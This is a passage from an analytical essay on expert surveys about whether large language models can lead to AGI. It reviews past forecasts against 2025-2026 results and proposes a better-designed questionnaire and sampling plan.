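Doubts about expert systems held up much better. An expert system applies hundreds or thousands of if-then rules, which engineers collect by questioning specialists. From 1980 the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used one, called XCON, to work out which parts each customer's order needed. The company estimated that XCON saved it tens of millions of dollars a year, and many large firms started similar projects.

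John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", argued in a 1984 essay that expert systems needed common sense. His example was MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics. For a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, it would prescribe two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die of untreated diarrhoea long before the two weeks were over. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus went further in *Mind over Machine* (1986), arguing that real experts don't work by following rules, so adding more rules could make a program competent but never expert.

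The market for the specialised computers that ran many of these programs collapsed in 1987, and companies found large sets of rules expensive to keep up to date. In 1984 Douglas Lenat began a much larger test of the approach with Cyc, an attempt to write down the common-sense knowledge that expert systems lacked. After more than three decades and millions of hand-written statements, it had not produced anything close to general intelligence. Both the insufficiency claim and the replacement claim have so far held true of expert systems. Companies still use rule-based software for jobs such as calculating taxes, so a method can be useful and profitable without leading to AGI.

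In both cases the critics had found a real limit. Researchers could remove the perceptron's limit by adding layers and a way to train them, and the result was still a neural network. Expert systems depended on people to supply their knowledge, and the obvious remedy, letting machines learn from data, meant switching to a different method. For each criticism of LLMs, it may therefore help to ask whether developers could fix the flaw and still have an LLM. Adding a lasting memory might be such a fix, but LeCun objects to next-token prediction, which is a defining feature of an LLM.

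Two famous cases aren't enough to estimate how often experts are wrong when they dismiss a method. Historians are drawn to dramatic reversals, and few people write about methods that researchers abandoned for good. The cases show that a dismissal can prove right or wrong, and that an expert verdict can be sound for the hardware and algorithms of its day but not hold for long.

### The mathematics forecast of 2025

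When LEAP asked in August and September 2025 whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. According to Murphy and colleagues, a quarter of the experts put the chance by 2040 below 30 percent, and another quarter above 81 percent. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one of them by the time of the survey.

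In November 2026, about 14 months after the survey, a proof made with AI reached the milestone by settling the Riemann hypothesis. This conjecture from 1859 concerns the distribution of prime numbers and is probably the best known of the seven. If we spread the median expert's 20 percent evenly over the period to the end of 2030, the chance of success within those 14 months was about 5 percent.

One surprise doesn't prove a forecast was unreasonable, since events with a 5 percent chance sometimes happen. But we can score the answers by squared error. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50 percent gets 0.25. The median forecast for 2030 scores (1 − 0.20)², or 0.64. The median for 2040 scores 0.16. For that year, the most sceptical quarter of the panel score worse than 0.49, and the most optimistic quarter score better than 0.04.

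The panel's reasons are more informative than the scores because some are definite claims. Many panelists with low forecasts thought the LLM paradigm could not do it, while most of those with high forecasts expected improved LLMs with tools such as Lean to be enough.

OpenAI had already released AI proofs of several other major conjectures in October. One was the local smoothing conjecture, a question from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI said that its models found the proof on 18 October and that a Lean version followed the next day. Another was the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate the best solution to hard problems. According to Scott Aaronson's blog post *The Mathocalypse*, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

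The models still failed on most problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, OpenAI gave the system behind its first October release about 4,000 research problems, and it solved or made progress on 372, about 9 percent. That would be an extraordinary rate for a human mathematician, though.

OpenAI's most advanced models still begin by learning to predict text, which is what makes something an LLM. The evidence is a chart OpenAI has published of how well its models predict text after pretraining. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the chart covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, including an unreleased one from November 2026, all measured on the same material from OpenAI's own code. This weakens a possible defense of the low forecasts, that these systems no longer belong to the LLM paradigm of 2025, but the chart does not reveal the models' architecture,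 since any network that assigns probabilities to text can receive such a score.

### The forecast for software tasks

LEAP's later software forecast is also starting to look too cautious. In the April and May 2026 wave, the median expert expected AI to first complete software tasks of eight hours or more with 80 percent reliability in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters gave 2028 and members of the public 2037.

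When the survey opened on 20 April, the best score was 1.5 hours. Reaching eight hours from there takes about 2.4 doublings, so the median expert was in effect predicting one doubling about every 21 months until mid-2030. The Mythos preview scored 3 hours and 6 minutes in May, which leaves only about 1.4 doublings. Reaching eight hours in mid-2030 would now mean one doubling every three years.

If the figure doubled every four months, as one of Field's interviewees assumed, it would have reached eight hours in October 2026. At half that speed, it would reach eight hours in April 2027. In May, METR tested a preview model from April, and Anthropic has released several stronger models since, so the May figure almost certainly understates what AI could do by December.

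These projections assume that the measure works for long tasks, which is uncertain. *My picture of the present in AI*, an overview on the forum LessWrong, describes METR's older benchmark as mostly saturated for measuring tasks that models complete half the time. A test can't show how much more a model can do once the model solves nearly everything in it. The 80 percent standard leaves more room because it is stricter, but developers also need harder tasks to measure future models.

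### Where the recent progress came from

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since 2023. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Kaplan explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, so comparing it with scores on capability tests can show how much a model gained after pretraining.

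The table combines figures from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of Kaplan's article. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI created by combining many benchmarks.

| Company | Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
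| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic | Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI | o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

The two companies measured loss on different data, so losses are comparable only between models from the same company. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one, so OpenAI's capability scores may be slightly too low.

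Between June 2024 and February 2025, Claude's score rose about ten points across three models while pretraining loss stayed the same. OpenAI's o1 scored 15 points higher than GPT-4o, also with no change in pretraining loss. GPT-4.5 was much better than o3 at predicting text but scored 12 points lower, because o3 had received far more reinforcement learning. The AAAI panel worked during roughly these months. Respondents who suspected that bigger pretraining runs were no longer the main source of progress were right. But the three Claude models may have shared one pretrained network, in which case their equal losses don't show that a larger run would have failed.

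Pretraining then also improved quickly. Cotra and Denain found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Growth in capability scores sped up much less, and Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that researchers disagree about why. One possible explanation is that OpenAI's models became especially good at predicting code like OpenAI's own, which would lower the measured loss without improving other abilities as much.

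Capabilities had already been improving faster for some time. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast in the last two years it studied as in the two years before. In its later report *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), it found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models.

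Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. According to 机器之心, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, including some that were the most capable in the world at the time. Kaplan thinks a company could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that number in a single training run. Anthropic has an interest in this argument, because it has asked for US laws to lower the threshold for regulating a developer from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁵. But the lower threshold would cover more of its own models, so the disclosure doesn't look like an attempt to escape regulation.

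Two other estimates are consistent with Kaplan's view that much of the progress came from better methods. One, in *My picture of the present in AI*, is a guess that algorithms account for 60 to 80 percent of overall progress. For the other, in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the published methods and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs and training settings made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, a developer using 2019 methods and data would need about 44 times as much computing power to match a model trained with 2025 methods and data. The models were tiny by 2026 standards, so the ratio may differ for large ones.

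Most of this falls short of a new paradigm. Filtering web pages more carefully isn't scaling in the strict sense, but it is a far smaller change than replacing an LLM with a world model.

Computing power still matters, because researchers use it to find the better algorithms. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

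Doubling the computing power for experiments without adding labour would then speed up progress by a factor of 2^0.45, or about 1.37. Kaplan calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A company might therefore need enormous data centres to discover a method that lets it train its next model cheaply.

### What the 2026 results mean for the "dead end" claims

Predictions that AI progress would stagnate in 2025 were wrong, and it had still not stagnated by December 2026. Models got better at predicting text, scored higher on tests of ability, and solved problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades. The companies' best internal models were also more capable than any they had released. Progress could still stop in 2027 or later.

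The insufficiency claim is harder to test because developers changed their data, training and software with every generation. The record therefore can't show what scaling alone would have achieved. If Kaplan is right about algorithms, the sceptics were correct that more computing power would not be the main source of progress. Even then, scaling alone might have reached the same point at greater expense. The models still fall short of the stricter definitions of AGI, so the claim's prediction about that goal remains open.

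Some people accepted the insufficiency claim because they thought LLMs could not produce original mathematics, and that reason no longer holds. Others doubt that a model can keep learning after its release or cope with the physical world, and a proof about prime numbers has little bearing on those doubts.

The replacement claim has held up less well. Its supporters expect the basic design of LLMs to prevent certain abilities, and some LEAP panellists had said that solving a Millennium Prize Problem would need a new architecture. Systems still trained first to predict text have since produced mathematics of that kind. As with the perceptron, developers overcame a supposed limit by adding to the method instead of abandoning it.

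How far this should change someone's mind depends on how special mathematics is. Suppose a person gave the replacement claim a 40 percent chance at the end of 2025. She thought AI had a 10 percent chance of helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem within a year if the claim was false, and a 4 percent chance if it was true. After the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, her probability for the claim should fall to

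(0.40 × 0.04) / (0.40 × 0.04 + 0.60 × 0.10) = 21 percent

Someone who agrees with LeCun that mathematics and programming are exceptions might have given the outcome an 8 percent chance, instead of 4 percent, if the claim was true. That person's confidence in the claim should then fall only from the same 40 percent to about 35 percent.

The history of expert systems supports the more cautious update. XCON did a difficult job well for years, and its success was no sign that rules would fail as a basis for common sense. Comparable progress by LLMs in areas where a computer can't check the answers, such as managing a long project with people who change their minds, would be stronger evidence against the replacement claim.

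### A bet on the transformer

The machine-learning researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush have a public bet on the architecture claim. The bet ends on 1 January 2027, and Frankle wins if "a Transformer-like model" then still holds the best results on most benchmarked tasks in natural language processing, according to *Is attention all you need?*, a Manifold prediction market based on the bet. Rush, who wrote a widely used guide to the transformer, took the other side.

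The transformer had an obvious weakness that a rival design could avoid. Standard attention compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Competing designs update a fixed-size summary with each new token, so doubling the length only doubles the work, but the summary may lose a detail that becomes important thousands of words later. Several developers have combined the two designs in one network, which would make it hard to say whether a winning model was "Transformer-like". The leading companies also publish little about how their models are built.

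Forecasters have mostly favoured Frankle. Traders on Manifold have put his chance of winning at 64 percent. Metaculus opened a very similar question in May 2024, and the forecast there has been 98 percent, though from only 19 forecasters. One Manifold trader stopped betting against the transformer after concluding that researchers would mostly give up looking for new architectures and work on reinforcement learning instead.

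Whoever wins, the result will provide little evidence about AGI, because a design that outperformed the transformer at language tasks would still be a language model.

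## How the surveys differ, and how to ask the question better

Since AAAI's survey, no learned society, conference or journal appears to have asked AI researchers directly whether current approaches can lead to AGI, so the survey's 76 percent figure from March 2025 is still the latest of its kind. The table compares it with the other main surveys and the interview study. For the interview study, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 people, and 25 agreed to take part.

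| Date | Who answered | Answers | Response rate | Proposition or question | Result | Claim tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2022 | Authors of at least two recent NLP papers | 327 | 5% | Scaled-up "established existing techniques" can solve any important NLP problem this century | 17% agreed | Insufficiency, for language tasks only |
| October 2023 | Authors at six AI venues | 1,714 on this question | 15% for the whole survey | When could machines do every task better and more cheaply than people? | 50% chance by 2047 | None |
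| November 2024 – January 2025 | Researchers in NLP, machine learning, neuroscience and other fields | 303 | Unknown | Future systems "based on a similar technology" will be intelligent | 60% disagreed | Insufficiency, loosely |
| Published March 2025 | AAAI's community | An unknown part of 475 | Unknown | "Scaling up current AI approaches" will yield AGI | 76% "unlikely" or "very unlikely" | Insufficiency |
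| August–September 2025 | Researchers at AI companies, universities and elsewhere | 21 of 25 interviewees | 14% | Will scaling trends continue until AI matches human AI researchers? | 12 expected this | Insufficiency, for AI research only |
| April–May 2026 | LEAP's experts on AI, economics and policy | At least 264, including superforecasters | About 7% of the recruitment list in early waves | When will most of the panel agree that AGI exists? | 80% chance before 2100; if so, median year 2050 | None |

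None of these questions tested the replacement claim, and they barely tested the stagnation and architecture claims. The closest question to the stagnation claim was about a fall in funding for NLP, and the closest to the architecture claim was about the value of research on new architectures. Every question about method tested some version of the insufficiency claim, but only AAAI's question was about AGI.

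The organisers who chose their respondents most systematically asked the least relevant questions. AI Impacts and LEAP worked from long lists of named experts but asked them to predict dates. AAAI asked about method but let respondents choose whether to answer that part of the survey.

### Three near misses

LEAP's question about what would enable or block AGI by 2040 is the closest thing to a newer survey, but the Forecasting Research Institute did not include the answers in its announcement.

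A task force of the Computing Community Consortium, which advises on American computing research, held roundtables with fellows of AAAI and other AI researchers in February and March 2025. The resulting paper, *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (Jensen, Danks and colleagues, 2025), describes six candidates for the next paradigm: neuro-symbolic, neuromorphic (using hardware that imitates nerve tissue), embodied, multi-agent, human-centred and quantum AI. It reports no votes. Jensen, Danks and colleagues chose futures that were "possible, but not necessarily likely", so a researcher could help to draw up such a list while expecting LLMs to remain the dominant approach.

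The third is a poll of 350 foreign-policy experts by the Council on Foreign Relations. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that 46 percent expected only a few actors to be able to build the most advanced AI in 2035, while 54 percent expected dozens. They suggest that the first group believes in scaling laws and the second expects breakthroughs that make AI cheaper, but this is a guess about the respondents' reasons. Someone might expect concentration because of export controls on chips, and a cheaper model could still be an LLM.

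### Words that respondents had to interpret

Even people who study AGI forecasts find it hard to define AGI consistently. The main text of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement sets the standard at the 90th-percentile professional, but a footnote describes a system that beats "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". Outperforming nine lawyers in ten is much easier than outperforming the best lawyer in the world, and a system could meet the first standard years before the second.

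In their 2022 survey, Michael and colleagues let respondents use their own definitions because some people would have objected to any definition the team chose. This is a sensible way to study attitudes, but it makes the answers hard to treat as forecasts.

"Current approaches" is easier to define. Genewein and colleagues describe the current paradigm in the usual way, but add that the finished model's parameters no longer change. They count improvements that already have a very large research community as evolutions of this paradigm, and they think AGI will need some of them. Someone with these views could have given AAAI either answer, because they would consider scaling up the frozen models of 2025 "unlikely" to produce AGI, but might consider scaling up those models along with their expected improvements "likely" to.

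AAAI's phrase "scaling up" also doesn't specify whether the methods stay fixed. At the yearly growth rates in the DeepMind estimates, five years of cheaper hardware and higher spending would multiply computing power by about 740 (3.75⁵). Including better algorithms, effective computing power would grow by a factor of about 180,000 (11.25⁵). Respondents who took the phrase to mean scaling alone were therefore judging much less progress than those who took it to mean scaling as companies actually do it.

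The question, as AAAI reports it, has no time limit either. A researcher who gives scaling a 15 percent chance of producing AGI by 2035 and a 60 percent chance by 2100 could answer "unlikely" if she is thinking about the next decade, or "likely" if she is thinking about the century. The NLP survey avoided this problem by specifying "this century", though few people can predict much about computing that far ahead.

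Dates should be calendar years, because "years from now" can make opinion appear to move when it has barely changed. *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022), an early summary of that year's AI Impacts survey, describes the forecast for human-level AI as about eight years shorter than in 2016, down from 45 years to 37. But the date itself had moved only from 2061 to 2059, and the other six years had simply passed. (The final paper gives 2060.)

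A word like "unlikely" covers a wide range of probabilities, so numbers are better, but the format in which a survey requests them can also change the answers. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) describes a case from 2023. When the institute asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5 percent. When it asked for a "1 in X" chance and gave examples of other unlikely events, the median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller. The effect should be far weaker for probabilities that are not close to zero, which covers most opinions about AGI. But someone who thinks LLMs will *never* reach AGI still needs a way to answer "less than 1 percent".

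### Who answers, and when

An open online survey shows how much the choice of respondents can matter. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, respondents to the previous year's edition gave a median date of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. LEAP's experts gave 2050 for AGI, even though LEAP's definition required less ability. LEAP's extra conditions, such as a majority vote of the panel, can hardly explain the 20-year gap.

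Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the forecasters who gave the earlier date, in a deliberate simplification, as junior AI professionals who worry about very bad outcomes. They were volunteers with a strong interest in the subject and clearly don't represent AI researchers as a whole. But their median forecasts of 2025 test scores were about right, while LEAP's panel has tended to guess too low. A self-selected group may therefore forecast well even though it is a poor measure of what the profession thinks.

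By December 2026, the AAAI answers on method were at least 20 months old and the NLP answers about four and a half years old. Respondents to both surveys answered before AI had settled any major conjecture in mathematics. We can't assume that they would all be more optimistic now, because not all of their doubts were about mathematics.

### How many people to ask

A survey needs fewer people than one might think. For a random sample from a large population, the number needed is

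*n* = *z*² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

where *m* is the margin of error, *p* is the share who give a certain answer, and *z* is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. Since nobody knows *p* in advance, survey designers use 0.5, which gives the largest value of *p*(1 − *p*), 0.25. For a margin of 5 percentage points,

*n* = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05² = 384

Halving the margin of error to 2.5 points would take four times as many people, or about 1,537. Sample size is not the main problem with these surveys, since by this formula 327 randomly chosen NLP researchers would have given a margin of 5.4 points, and 475 randomly chosen members of AAAI's community a margin of 4.5.

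Collecting more answers would not fix the self-selection. Suppose half of all researchers doubt that scaling will suffice, and 20 percent of the doubters answer a survey but only 10 percent of the others do. If the organisers invite 1,000 people, they get 100 answers from doubters and 50 from the rest, so 67 percent of the answers express doubt. If they invite 100,000 people, they get 15,000 answers, and the share is still 67 percent. The larger survey has a margin of error of less than one point, but it overstates the share of doubters by 17 points.

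Survey money is better spent on persuading a smaller group to answer than on inviting a larger one. At the NLP survey's 5 percent response rate, getting 384 answers would take 7,680 invitations. At the 47 percent rate of the survey of philosophers, it would take 817, and the missing answers could change the result much less.

### How employers can move the headline figure

The mix of employers can shift a result even if every group answers honestly and in large numbers. Imagine a survey of 400 academics and 100 company researchers, in which 80 percent of the academics and 40 percent of the company researchers doubt that scaling will suffice. The headline figure would be

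0.80 × 80% + 0.20 × 40% = 72%

If academics actually make up a smaller share of the field, each group's answers should count in proportion to its real size.

| Academics in the field | Company researchers in the field | Share who doubt scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (as in the sample) | 20% | 72% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 30% | 70% | 52% |

From the same 500 answers, a newspaper could report either that nearly three-quarters of experts doubt scaling or that experts are evenly divided, depending on how much weight academics get. Cutting the academics' weight by 10 percentage points lowers the share who doubt scaling by 4 points, a tenth of the gap between the groups.

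Reweighting also makes the result less precise. In the last row, 100 company researchers carry 70 percent of the weight, and the margin of error rises from about 4 points to about 7, even if both groups are random samples.

The invented gap of 40 points is larger than the 24-point gap that Michael and colleagues found when they asked whether private firms had too much influence on NLP. In their survey, 82 percent of academics and 58 percent of industry researchers said yes. Counting the two groups equally would give 70 percent, rather than the published 74 percent for all respondents. Where researchers work probably affects their answers to that question more than to most, so a shift of 20 points in the AAAI figure seems unlikely. AAAI could settle the matter by releasing the answers to its AGI question by employer.

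### A draft questionnaire

A better survey would begin with three definitions. AGI could have the meaning in the main text of LEAP's announcement, so that researchers can compare the results. An LLM would be any network whose training begins with predicting large amounts of text, whatever its architecture and whatever else it learns from. "Current methods" would be those that companies were using on a stated day, here 1 January 2027. Respondents would then answer five questions with percentages:

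1. *Stagnation.* What is the probability that the best LLM-based system's score on a named index of many tests will rise less than a quarter as much in 2028 and 2029 as it did in 2025 and 2026?
2. *Insufficiency.* Suppose developers keep the methods of 1 January 2027 and add only computing power, data and parameters. What is the probability that this produces AGI by the end of 2035? By the end of 2050?
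3. *Replacement.* What is the probability that AGI exists by the end of 2050, whatever the method? If it does, what is the probability that something other than an LLM does most of the first such system's reasoning and planning?
4. *Architecture.* What is the probability that, at the end of 2030, the highest-scoring language model with public weights uses attention in fewer than half of its layers?
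5. *Colleagues.* What will the median answer to the second part of question 3 be among university researchers? Among company researchers?

The answers to questions 1 and 4 will eventually be known, so the organisers can check which respondents forecast well. Limiting question 4 to models with public weights avoids arguments about secret designs, and the rule about layers specifies in advance how to classify hybrids. Question 2 will probably never have a known answer, because no company will freeze its methods for decades. It is still worth asking because it expresses the insufficiency claim without the ambiguous phrase "scaling up".

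Question 3 refers to reasoning and planning because an AGI built around a world model might still use an LLM to talk to people. Asking whether the system "contains" an LLM would wrongly count it as LLM-based. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how AI models' own values affect their answers, asked models for a single probability of reaching AGI through LLMs by 2035. A person could give a low number either because AGI seems far off or because LLMs seem the wrong method, so Question 3 has two parts to separate these reasons. The study's prompts also opened with a post by Gary Marcus criticising LLMs, because the experiment varied which company the post tagged. In a survey of people, such an opening would influence the answers.

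Two researchers could both have ticked "very unlikely" in AAAI's survey and still disagree about whether AGI will be built mainly on an LLM. Suppose both give scaling alone a 2 percent chance of producing AGI by 2050, and give AGI by any route a 60 percent chance by then. The first expects to add memory and a world model to an LLM, and thinks that if AGI arrives, there is a 10 percent chance it will be built mainly on something else. The second wants to start again, and puts that chance at 95 percent. The first therefore gives AGI built mainly on an LLM a 54 percent chance by 2050 (0.60 × 0.90), and the second gives it 3 percent (0.60 × 0.05).

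A follow-up could ask people who expect another kind of system to describe it in their own words. Offering the six futures from Jensen and colleagues as answer choices would be a mistake, because a multi-agent system can consist entirely of LLMs and a neuro-symbolic system can contain one.

The question about colleagues' beliefs should come last, after respondents have stated their own. It is worth including because NLP researchers misjudged each other on more than the scaling statement. Michael et al. also asked which kind of work would produce the most influential advances of the next ten years. Respondents expected scaling up hardware and data to be the most popular choice, but more of them chose better ways of formulating problems and designing tasks.

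Analysts shouldn't give more weight to confident answers. The Kent Clark Center, which publishes the votes of a standing panel of economists, also shows results weighted by each economist's confidence. But in the NLP survey, people who were "completely confident" in their guesses about colleagues' views had the largest average error, 20.9 points, compared with 18.5 for those who were "slightly confident".

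The survey should be short, with questions about age and employer at the end. Højer and colleagues received 303 complete responses and 86 incomplete ones, and many people left after the opening section on their background. Respondents should also be able to say that they can't judge a question or consider it badly posed. The organisers should publish how many did so and how many people answered each question.

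### Whom to ask, and how often

The organisers should draw separate random samples from four groups: authors at the main machine-learning conferences, research staff at the companies that train the leading models, AI researchers in other areas such as robotics and symbolic AI, and cognitive scientists. They should publish each group's results separately, so that anyone who wants a single figure can choose and justify their own weights.

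Each large group needs about 384 answers for a margin of 5 points. A small group needs fewer, because each answer covers more of it. If the group has *N* members, the number falls to

384 / (1 + 383/*N*)

which is about 278 for a group of 1,000.

Company researchers will be the hardest to reach, as LEAP's recruitment showed. The companies could let an outside body pick names at random from their staff lists and keep the answers anonymous. Publishing each person's vote, as the Kent Clark Center does, makes experts accountable and shows who declined to answer, but employees who know about unreleased models could hardly answer freely under their own names.

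Running the survey twice a year would be reasonable. With only two surveys, in 2022 and 2023, nobody can say for certain which event changed the AI Impacts forecast. Half of the respondents in each round should have answered before, to show who has changed their mind, and half should be new, in case people who stay on the panel differ from those who leave.

Question 2's date needs care because "current methods" will mean something different in 2028. The organisers could randomly give half the respondents the original date and the other half a new one. If doubts about scaling fell only among people given the new date, that would suggest the methods had improved. If they fell equally in both halves, researchers would have changed their minds about the methods of January 2027.
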